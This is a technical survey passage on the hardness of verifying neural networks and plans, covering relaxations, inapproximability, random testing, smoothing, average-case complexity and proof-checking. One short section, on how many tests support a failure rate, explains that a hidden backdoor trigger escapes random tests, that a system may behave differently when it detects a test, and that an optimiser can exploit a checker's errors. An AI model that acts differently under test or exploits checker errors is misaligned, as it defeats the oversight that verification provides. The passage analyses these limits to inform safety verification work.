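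The network from the first section has h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = h₁ − h₂, and y must stay below 0.6. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1. The triangle relaxation gives 0.75, the maximum of (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1), reached at x = 0.5. Neither bound is below 0.6, so the verifier splits on h₁. If x is at most 0, both units are inactive and y is 0. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and the relaxation gives y ≤ x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is at most 0.5. These two cases prove the network safe without a split on h₂.

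In other networks, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Suppose a network adds up n copies of max(0, x) − max(0, x), each with its own input, and the output must stay below 0.5. The output is always 0, but each copy that the verifier hasn't split adds 0.5 to the triangle bound, so the verifier can't finish a case until it has split all n copies. That takes 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for n = 30. Bounding each copy separately and adding the results would take only 60 cases.

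No order of splitting helps in this example, but in most networks the order matters a great deal. *Counterexample Guided Branching* argues that the size of network a verifier can handle depends on how it chooses the next unit to split.

### What convex relaxations cannot prove

The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU unit, so no relaxation that looks at one unit at a time can be tighter. How much this limit matters depends on the function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly. With two inputs, this fails even for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as b + max(0, a − b). If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle allows an output of 1.5 at a = b = 1. According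 to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, earlier work proved that no other ReLU network for this function avoids the problem.

A multi-neuron relaxation puts conditions on several units at once. For the 30 copies above, it can include the condition h₁ = h₂ for each pair, which gives the exact maximum without any splits. But conditions on groups of units take much longer to compute, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few units. They choose these units with the rules that branch and bound uses for splits, since both methods need the units whose triangles are too loose. They added this method to the verifier Marabou, which then solved 49% more queries in 17% less time on networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared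 it with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the figures don't show how it ranks against other verifiers.

Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a limit too, even if they use the tightest possible conditions for each layer. In their example, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes

- u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

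The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a true minimum of 1 over the network's inputs. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. But a relaxation that treats layers separately cannot exclude the point, so it cannot prove that the output stays above 0.5.

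Mao and colleagues can make the error as large as they like by making the numbers larger. Their result also covers relaxations that combine any fixed number of layers, and networks with sigmoid or tanh units. They get around this limit either by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units that leave the network's function unchanged, or by splitting the input region into convex pieces. Neither method provides a fast exact verifier for all networks. If the extra units and the tightest conditions were always quick to compute, P would equal NP.

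### Why a small error can be as hard as none

These examples don't rule out a fast method whose error never exceeds, say, 1%. Ruling one out requires a reduction with a gap. Suppose a reduction turns every "yes" instance of an NP-complete problem into a network whose maximum is at least A, and every "no" instance into one whose maximum is at most some smaller value B. Any method that always came within a factor smaller than A/B of the true maximum could distinguish the two cases, so approximating the maximum that closely is NP-hard.

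Soltanalian's reduction, which counts satisfied clauses, leaves only a small gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and can be as high as (m − 1)/3 if it isn't. With 2,400 clauses, these values are 800 and about 799.7, so an estimate with a 1% error isn't accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

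Johan Håstad widened the gap in 1997 by proving that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable or no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ⅞ + ε of its clauses, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. His proof builds on the PCP theorem of 1992, which shows how to rewrite any proof of satisfiability so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably notice an error.

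The fraction ⅞ is the best possible. A random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false with probability ⅛, so on average it satisfies ⅞ of the clauses. An algorithm can always reach this average by fixing one variable at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

Håstad's theorem implies that, for Soltanalian's networks with 2,400 clauses, it is NP-hard to distinguish a maximum of 800 from one barely above 700. Approximating the maximum within any factor below 8/7 is therefore NP-hard. A factor of 8/7 is trivial for these networks because the maximum always lies between 700 and 800.

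### Approximating maxima and Lipschitz constants

For ReLU networks in general, approximating the maximum output is hard no matter how large the allowed factor is. Subtracting (m − 1)/3 from the output of Soltanalian's network and applying one more ReLU makes the maximum ⅓ if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. Even an estimate within a factor of a million must be 0 when the true maximum is 0 and positive when it is ⅓, so computing one determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

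Froese and colleagues credit their 2025 paper with proving that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard. Their newer work shows that the previous section's limits for networks with few inputs also apply to approximation.

A multiplicative error bound is hard to meet when the true value is near 0, and an engineer may care more about absolute error. But Håstad's gap limits absolute approximation too. An estimate always within 49 of the true maximum would distinguish 800 from a value just above 700, so it is NP-hard to guarantee an absolute error of about 6% of the largest output these networks could have.

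The same argument applies to the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. The constant is 0 if a final ReLU makes the output 0 everywhere, and positive otherwise. Approximating it within any factor is therefore NP-hard for networks with at least three layers, counting the output layer. According to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that it is also NP-hard to approximate, within any constant factor, how far an input can move before the network's classification changes.

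A fast relaxation always gives a valid bound, but these results limit how tight that bound can be. Unless P equals NP, for any fixed factor, there are networks where the bound differs from the true maximum by more than that factor.

Approximation does work for input-convex networks with one hidden layer and few inputs. The slope in each region is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. If we measure changes by ordinary distance, computing it exactly is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d. But the sum that extends farthest in a given direction comes from the units whose weights point that way, so trying enough directions gives a good estimate. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Vladimir Shenmaier that achieves a relative error of ε in time (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial. With five inputs and an error of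 10%, the first factor is 21⁵, or about 4 million, however wide the hidden layer is. The algorithm is randomized and succeeds with probability at least 63%, but the chance that ten runs all fail is below 1 in 20,000.

### Nearly optimal policies

In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) asked whether a planner that sees only part of the state can quickly find a policy close to the best one. The value of a policy is its expected total reward. They measured error in two ways. A relative error of ε means the policy's value is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value. An additive error of k means its value is at most k less than the best.

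One hardness result concerns policies that react only to the current observation. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a POMDP that goes through the clauses one at a time. The planner sees a variable's name but not its clause, and answers "true" or "false". Since it reacts only to the name, it must give a variable the same value in every clause. It earns a large reward if its answers satisfy every clause, and 1 otherwise.

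For a relative error of 90%, the large reward is 20. If the formula is satisfiable, the planner must find a policy worth at least 2. Every policy is worth either 1 or 20, so the planner has to find one worth 20, which is a satisfying assignment. For an error of 99%, the large reward is 200. By the same reasoning, finding a policy at least as good as the average policy is NP-hard.

When the planner gets no observations and follows a fixed list of actions, repetition creates the gap. As in the reduction by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, the planner has to set all the variables without knowing which of m clauses the process has picked at random. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the planner fails with probability at least 1/m. The process repeats this m² times, and the planner reaches the goal only if it succeeds every time. Its best probability of success is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable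 and at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²) if it isn't, which is about one in a billion for 20 clauses. So even estimating this probability with an additive error of 0.49 would be enough to solve an NP-complete problem.

The table lists the main results. The first three rows apply when the number of steps is limited.

| What the algorithm has to find | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that reacts only to the current observation | Relative, any fixed ε below 1 | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
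| A list of actions for a planner that sees nothing | Relative, any fixed ε below 1 | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| The value of the best policy that uses all past observations | Relative, any fixed ε below 1 | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE |
| The best average reward over unlimited time, with no observations | Relative, any fixed ε below 1 | No algorithm at all |
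| A policy for a fully observable MDP whose states are described by facts | Additive, any fixed k | EXPTIME-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm |

The proof behind the last row does not rule out a fast way to find a policy within 1% of the best. It uses rewards with too many digits to write out, and an additive error of k is negligible compared with rewards that large.

The two measures are closely related when rewards can be arbitrarily large. If we multiply every reward by 1,000, an algorithm with an additive error of k has an error of k/1,000 in the original units. An algorithm that achieved some fixed additive error on every instance could therefore achieve any relative error. This doesn't work when the value is a probability of staying safe, because a probability can't exceed 1.

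Lusena and colleagues report a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko on POMDPs in which at most q states share an observation. For any fixed q, the best probability of reaching a goal can be approximated within a constant additive error. This is consistent with the hardness result for a planner that sees nothing, because all states then share one observation, so q equals the number of states and is not fixed.

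Discounting also helps when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less with every step. All rewards after the first 66 steps then add up to less than 0.01, so an algorithm can plan for 66 steps, ignore the rest, and keep the additive error below 0.01, although the exact question is undecidable. Planning those 66 steps may still take exponential time. Discounted rewards can also be a poor fit for safety, because a disaster after the 66th step counts for almost nothing.

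### How many tests support a failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives. The probability that it passes N independent random tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is 3/N or more, this bound is at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. So after N tests without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

We need about three billion tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, the figure that aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures per hour of flight. These tests would take 50 minutes in a simulator that runs a million per second, but 95 years in the real world at one per second. A single failure in N tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and if the engineers then change the system, they have to start counting again.

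The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so it is useful where verification is infeasible, but it limits only how common failures are. In the two-unit network that must keep its output below 0.4, the violating inputs run from 0.4 to 0.6, which is 10% of the allowed range. Thirty random tests would find one about 96% of the time. If the output must instead stay below 0.499, only 0.1% of the inputs violate the requirement, and about the same chance of finding one takes about 3,000 tests.

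Random tests can also estimate a fixed plan's probability of success, which is PP-hard to compute exactly (discussed in the section on planning). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, about 18,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate it within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

All these figures require the tests to come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 100, showing that the failure rate in use is below 10⁻⁹ takes 300 billion tests.

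An adversary can make c enormous. Suppose a network has a backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit pattern. A random test contains the trigger with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so three billion tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every input and make the network fail every time. The same problem arises without an attacker if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

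### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with one that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee for normally distributed noise in 2019.

Suppose the original classifier returns "stop sign" for a fraction p of all noisy copies of an image, where p is more than ½. If an attacker changes the image, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. The image is then σΦ⁻¹(p) from the plane, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a fraction p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. No change smaller than this distance can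 alter the smoothed label. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, but the bound from the previous subsection applies. If 1,000 noisy copies all give "stop sign", then p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is about 1.37. If a million copies all agree, the distance is about 2.26. An attacker cannot undermine these random tests by choosing an unusual image, because the classifier adds the noise after the attacker has chosen it.

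The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original may still mislabel images within the guaranteed distance, and deciding whether it does is as hard as before. The smoothed classifier must run the network many times for each prediction, and it can be less accurate because it works with noisy images. More noise increases the guaranteed distance for a given p, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to lower p.

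The guarantee is also weak against small changes to every pixel at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each changes by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total distance is 0.003 × √150,528, or about 1.16. A guaranteed distance of 1.16 therefore allows every number to change by at most 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

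## Typical, random and perturbed instances

The hardness results so far concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks and planning problems that engineers rarely encounter. To find out whether a verifier or planner is fast on more typical instances, we have to specify how those instances arise.

### What "easy on average" means

In 1986, Leonid Levin defined a distributional problem as a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. He used a single distribution over instances of all sizes, but researchers often use a separate one for each size. For ReLU verification, the distribution for a given size might fix the architecture and specification and draw every weight from a normal distribution.

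*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that expected running time fails as a measure of average difficulty because whether an algorithm counts as efficient can depend on the type of computer. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, the exception adds only one step to the average. On a slower type of computer that needs t² steps to do what the first does in t, the exception takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. The same algorithm would count as efficient on the first computer and exponential on the second. The median is too lenient a measure, because an algorithm could take exponential time on 30% of inputs without affecting it.

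Levin's definition instead amounts to requiring that, for a random input of size n, the probability that the algorithm runs for more than T steps is at most p(n)/Tᶜ, for some polynomial p and some constant c above 0. This allows long runs if they are rare enough for their length. The algorithm above meets this condition on both computers. On the slower one, p(n) = n² and c = ½ are enough, because the only run longer than n⁴ steps takes 4ⁿ steps and has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

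An errorless algorithm is never wrong but may return "unknown" on rare instances, while a heuristic algorithm always answers but may be wrong on rare instances.

### Why NP-hardness does not settle the typical case

A reduction turns formulas into instances with a very specific structure. The networks that Soltanalian built from 3-SAT formulas have weights such as ⅔ and −1 in a fixed pattern that random weights would almost never match. An algorithm could therefore fail on all of his networks and still succeed on nearly every random one.

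To derive average-case hardness from NP-hardness, researchers would need a reduction that turns every formula into instances that look random. An algorithm that is right on most random instances could then solve any formula. Such reductions exist for PSPACE and EXPTIME. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found one for a problem in NP, finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Nobody has shown that his version of the problem is NP-hard. For NP-complete problems, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a reduction cannot work if it fixes all its queries to the average-case algorithm in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

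P could differ from NP even if every problem in NP is easy on typical instances. Ilango and Lombardi, in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, note that, as far as is known, NP could even be easy on average and exponentially hard in the worst case. Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, ruled out part of this possibility. He showed that if some problem in NP takes exponential time in the worst case, and each of its "yes" instances has exactly one valid proof, then some problem in NP is hard on average.

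He also proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy were easy on average, an algorithm could solve each of them in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case. The goal is to replace that bound with a polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that this problem is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. They also show that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot answer that question.

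Hard distributions probably exist, because cryptography depends on them. A cipher is secure only if recovering a randomly chosen key is hard, so every secure cipher supplies a problem in NP that is hard on average. If such a problem exists, every NP-hard problem is hard for some distribution that a program can sample, as Bogdanov and Trevisan point out. But for ReLU verification, that distribution would consist of instances that encode ciphers, so we can infer little from it about ordinary networks.

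### Random 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT is the most studied natural distribution. Each of m clauses contains three of n variables, chosen at random and each negated with probability ½. A given assignment satisfies a clause with probability ⅞, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (⅞)ᵐ. For 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, that is about 10⁻⁴⁷, which is also an upper bound on the probability that the formula is satisfiable.

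Formulas stop being satisfiable even earlier, near 4.27 clauses per variable. With 1,000 variables, nearly every formula with well under 4,270 clauses is satisfiable, and nearly every one with well over 4,270 is not. The figure comes from experiments and physicists' calculations. When Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote their survey, mathematicians had proved only that the change happens between 3.51 and 4.51. Up to about 3.5 clauses per variable, efficient algorithms provably find a satisfying assignment for most formulas.

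Above the threshold, a program could output "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula. It would almost always be right about random formulas, so it counts as a heuristic algorithm. But someone could pick an assignment and keep only the random clauses that the assignment makes true. The resulting formula would be satisfiable even with 6,000 clauses, and the program would still output "unsatisfiable".

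A refuter is a program that answers "unsatisfiable" only when it has proved that a formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise answers "unknown". One simple refuter for random formulas with n variables and m three-entry clauses picks a variable x and tries both values. Setting x to true removes "not x" from the roughly 3m/(2n) clauses that contain it, leaving two-entry clauses, which a fast exact algorithm can check for satisfiability. Random two-entry clauses almost certainly contradict each other once they noticeably outnumber the variables, so the method needs more than about ⅔n² clauses in total.

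Better refuters use a variant of the triangle reduction from the first section. It turns a formula with m clauses into a network, and if the formula is satisfiable, the network contains a set of m points with no lines between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix that records the lines give an upper limit on the size of any such set, and a limit below m proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Later methods use eigenvalues in other ways and need only on the order of n^1.5 clauses.

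| Event | Number of clauses | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every formula becomes unsatisfiable | 4.27n | 4,270 |
| Most formulas are known to have short proofs of unsatisfiability | n^1.4 | about 15,800 |
| Known polynomial-time refuters succeed | n^1.5 | about 31,600 |
| The simple refuter succeeds | ⅔n² | about 667,000 |

The two middle rows leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough size of the gap. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved the n^1.4 result in 2006, but nobody knows how to find those proofs of unsatisfiability in polynomial time. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) calls closing the gap between n^1.4 and n^1.5 more or less the main open problem in the field.

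### Feige's hypothesis

A clause is true if exactly one of its three entries is true, or if all three are. These patterns are

TFF, FTF, FFT, TTT.

Four patterns make an odd number of a clause's three entries true: TTT, TFF, FTF and FFT. In any two of the three positions, each of the combinations TT, TF, FT and FF occurs exactly once. If a satisfying assignment produced the four patterns equally often, a method that examines only two entries at a time could not distinguish them from independent coin flips. Feige proved in 2002 that efficient tests can rule out every other kind of satisfying assignment for nearly all random formulas with enough clauses per variable. The remaining assignments make an odd number of entries true in almost every clause. If they did so in every clause, a program could write the clauses as linear equations and solve them, but the few exceptions prevent this.

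Feige conjectured that for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large constant Δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random formulas with Δn clauses, that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses. The conjecture covers only algorithms that never issue a false certificate.

Researchers have proved versions of Feige's hypothesis for particular kinds of algorithm. Most satisfiability solvers rely on resolution, which combines two clauses such as (p or q) and (not p or r) into (q or r). Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson showed that for most random formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) proves the hypothesis for algorithms that use only statistics about the clauses. The claimed refutations of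 the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't contradict Feige's hypothesis, because the new algorithms take more than polynomial time.

However, the corresponding hypothesis for quantum 3-SAT appears to be false. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that refutes most random quantum formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable. The algorithm uses conflicts between quantum clauses that share a variable. Ordinary clauses don't conflict in this way, so the result doesn't refute the original hypothesis, but the algorithm works even though the quantum problem also has the coin-flip obstacle.

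Proving a system safe resembles proving that a formula has no solution. Suppose an engineer draws a random formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses and uses Soltanalian's reduction to turn it into a network of 24,000 ReLU units. The network's output exceeds a threshold just below 2,000 only if the formula is satisfiable. She can be almost certain that the output never exceeds the threshold, because the chance that the formula is satisfiable is less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. But she can be this confident only because she knows how the formula was drawn. If a supplier gives her a network of the same kind, the supplier may have planted a solution, and she has no known efficient way to prove that none exists.

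### Random planning problems

Bylander analysed random planning problems in 1996. In one of his models, every action has a fixed number of random preconditions and random effects, and the difficulty depends on how many actions there are.

With few actions, a planner can usually prove that no plan exists by finding a goal fact that is false at the start and that no action makes true. Suppose there are 1,000 facts, 100 goals that are still false, and actions that each set two random facts to random values. An action then makes a particular goal true with probability 1/1,000. With 2,000 actions, there is a 14% chance that no action makes a particular goal true, and the chance that every goal has at least one action that makes it true is below one in a million. With 10,000 actions, the chance that every goal has such an action is over 99%, so this check almost never proves that no plan exists.

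With many more actions to choose from, a planner can usually reach the goal by repeatedly taking any action that brings it closer. The number of actions needed grows exponentially with the number of each action's preconditions and effects, because they all have to be right at once. For example, a random action with three preconditions is available in about one state in eight.

The hard instances lie between these two regions. In 2004, Jussi Rintanen tested planners on them and found that a planner using satisfiability outperformed two using heuristic local search. The check for unreachable facts is worth running first in an audit because it takes a single pass through the actions. But real planning problems have a structure that random ones lack, so an auditor can't tell which region they belong to by counting their actions.

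### Smoothed analysis

Most real data contain small errors, so an instance that is hard only for exact values may never come up. Smoothed analysis accounts for this. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and we average the running time over the noise alone.

The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programs. The inequalities of a linear program enclose a region with flat faces, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the objective, until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted n-dimensional cube on which the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. For n = 40, that takes as many steps as the 40-switch counter from the planning section. The method is nevertheless fast on practical problems, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in a 2004 paper. They added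 normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the coefficients and proved that, for one version of the method, the expected number of steps is polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. Noise removes the long route around the cube because that route depends on the exact tilt of the faces.

Noise also makes some 3-SAT formulas easier to refute. Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar (2021), in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation*, take any formula on n variables and flip each negation with probability 1%. If the formula has at least n^1.5 clauses, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm almost always refutes the result, as it would a fully random formula. They describe the hard formulas as "islands of pathology" surrounded by formulas that are easy to refute.

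### Noise in a network's weights

Soltanalian shows that noise does not help ReLU verification in the same way. He takes a network with weights between −1 and 1, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant, then rounds them and clips them to the range from −2 to 2. He proves that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every base network unless NP lies in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP equals P, so they expect NP not to lie in it.

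An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT would not prove this, because noise could change the answer. The gap of ⅓ between a satisfiable formula and one that narrowly fails leaves a margin of ⅙ on each side of the threshold. With 2,400 clauses, the network has up to about 33,600 weights and constants, and small errors in them could add up to much more than ⅙.

Soltanalian therefore starts with a gap that grows with the number of clauses m. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. For 2,400 clauses, the maximum is either 800 or at most 720, and the margin is 40.

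He then bounds how far noise can move the output. A weight leading into a hidden unit multiplies an input of at most 1, and the unit's output weight is at most 2 after clipping. Changing the first weight by some amount therefore changes the network's output by at most twice that amount. The sum of these multipliers over all weights and constants is at most 23m. The errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/2,048, and their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average total change is at most about 23m × 0.8/2,048, or 0.009m. For 2,400 clauses that is about 22, roughly half the margin.

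The total also stays close to its average, because it is a sum of many independent errors. With m clauses, the noise leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The chance that the noise changes the answer is therefore at most about 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses, the smallest number the proof uses, and at most about 10⁻¹³⁰ for 2,400 clauses.

A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. A program could turn a formula into a network, add the noise itself and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The verifier would finish within that time in at least 99% of cases, and its answer for the noisy network would almost always be correct for the original formula.

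The result of Guruswami and colleagues is compatible with this theorem because their noise changes the formula itself. To flip a negation in Soltanalian's network, the noise would have to turn a weight of 1 into −1, a change of 4,096 standard deviations.

His simulations illustrate why the margin has to grow. He measured the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the right answer in half of all cases. When the margin increased in proportion to the network's size, this level stayed near 0.0011 as the network grew 128 times larger. With a fixed margin, it fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

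The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify, because its base networks encode formulas chosen for their difficulty and the noise is too small to obscure them. It also doesn't rule out fast verification for networks with few inputs, few unstable units or large safety margins that result from training. The theorem comes from a single-author technical report, so it has had much less scrutiny than the simplex result. But its main ingredients are well established, and Soltanalian outlines a second proof that starts from a different NP-hard problem.

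### Which distribution fits a safety question

Trained networks come from a distribution that a program can sample by rerunning the training process with new random seeds. But no simple formula describes how their weights depend on one another and on the data, so nobody can derive the average difficulty of verifying them. An engineer can only estimate it by training many networks and timing the verifier on each. These measurements apply to that training process and that kind of specification, and verification times could differ for a larger network or a different data set.

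An average-case guarantee also fails if someone chooses the instance after seeing the verifier. Levin showed that for one distribution, any algorithm that solves an NP problem well on average yields one that solves it in the worst case. A later proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi uses a distribution that favours instances with short descriptions. "The first network of size n on which this verifier fails" is a short description, so the failure can't be rare under this distribution. No efficient program can sample the distribution, but by the same reasoning, an instance that is rare among random ones may be easy for an adversary to specify.

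Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can build a model with hidden behaviour that no efficient test detects. Wurm contrasts this with his own proof that backdoor detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which leaves open the possibility that many backdoors are easy to find.

An optimiser can select rare failures without any hostile intent. Suppose a heuristic checker wrongly approves one in a million random plans, and a planner generates ten million such plans and picks the highest-scoring one the checker approves. About ten unsafe plans will get through. If they score well because they take a shortcut through a forbidden state, the planner will probably choose one of them. An errorless checker would return "unknown" for these plans. If the designer rejects every plan that has no proof of safety, the planner may lose some good plans, but it can't exploit the checker's mistakes.

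## Finding a proof of safety and checking one

Rejecting every plan that lacks a proof of safety is practical only if someone can find such proofs and the designer can check them with little computation. Checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one, but the amount depends on the kind of evidence.

A plan is the easiest to check. A program simulates it, testing each action's preconditions and checking that no state along the way is forbidden. This takes time proportional to the plan's length, perhaps a few hundred operations for a 50-step plan. With 40 actions to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁸⁰ sequences of that length. The advantage of checking a plan over finding one shrinks if the plan is enormous, like the trillion steps of the 40-switch counter, or if actions have random outcomes.

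Checking a counterexample to a network's safety takes one run of the network. For an ACAS Xu network, that is about 13,000 multiplications, whereas the search for a counterexample may have to cover 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns.

A proof that a network is safe for all inputs may have to be very long. Some safe networks have short proofs, as the two-unit network did. But Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if some proof system gave every safe network a polynomial-length proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

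### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 for computers that run programs from unknown suppliers. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the host's safety policy, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The host checks the proof before running the program and, as *BlockCert* (2025) explains, doesn't need to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy.

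The same division of labour suits neural network verifiers, which are large programs with bugs and rounding errors. Proving a whole verifier correct is nearly infeasible, but the verifier can output a proof for each answer of "safe", and a much simpler program can check the proof.

### What the proof contains

Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, a branch-and-bound verifier, to produce proofs. Each proof is a tree of case splits, with a short list of numbers for every case the verifier has ruled out.

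The two-unit network shows what these numbers do. It has h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = h₁ − h₂, and y must stay below 0.6. Suppose some input gives y ≥ 0.6, and split on h₁:

- If h₁ is inactive, then y = −h₂. Adding h₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 0, so 0.6 ≤ 0.
- If h₁ is active, then y = x − h₂. Adding half of h₂ ≥ 0 to half of h₂ ≥ 2x − 1 gives h₂ ≥ x − ½. So y ≤ ½, and 0.6 ≤ 0.5.

The proof consists of the split and the multipliers, which are 1 in the first case and ½ and ½ in the second. A checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the result is a contradiction. How the verifier found the multipliers doesn't affect the check. By Farkas's lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

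Each case therefore has a short proof, and the length of the whole proof depends mainly on the number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of units. The proof also contains lemmas, which are tighter bounds the verifier derived along the way. For example, if a ReLU unit's output is at most 5, so is its weighted sum.

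### How large the proofs get

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 instances were safe, and its proofs contained over 1.46 million cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding errors. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the errors in its proofs. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average.

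Storing the proofs was harder. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Each list has up to about 600 entries, one for every equation that describes the network, so a proof for a network with 13,000 weights can contain about 180 million numbers. The verifier ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 instances.

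Many of the lemmas were unnecessary. The 2025 method works backwards from each contradiction, keeps the lemmas that the contradiction depends on and deletes the rest. The table gives averages for three benchmarks, on which trimming slowed the verifier by 5% to 24%. The solving times are for the original verifier, without trimming.

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | After trimming | Solving time | Checking time | After trimming |
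|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s | 66 s | 8 s |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.55 s | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

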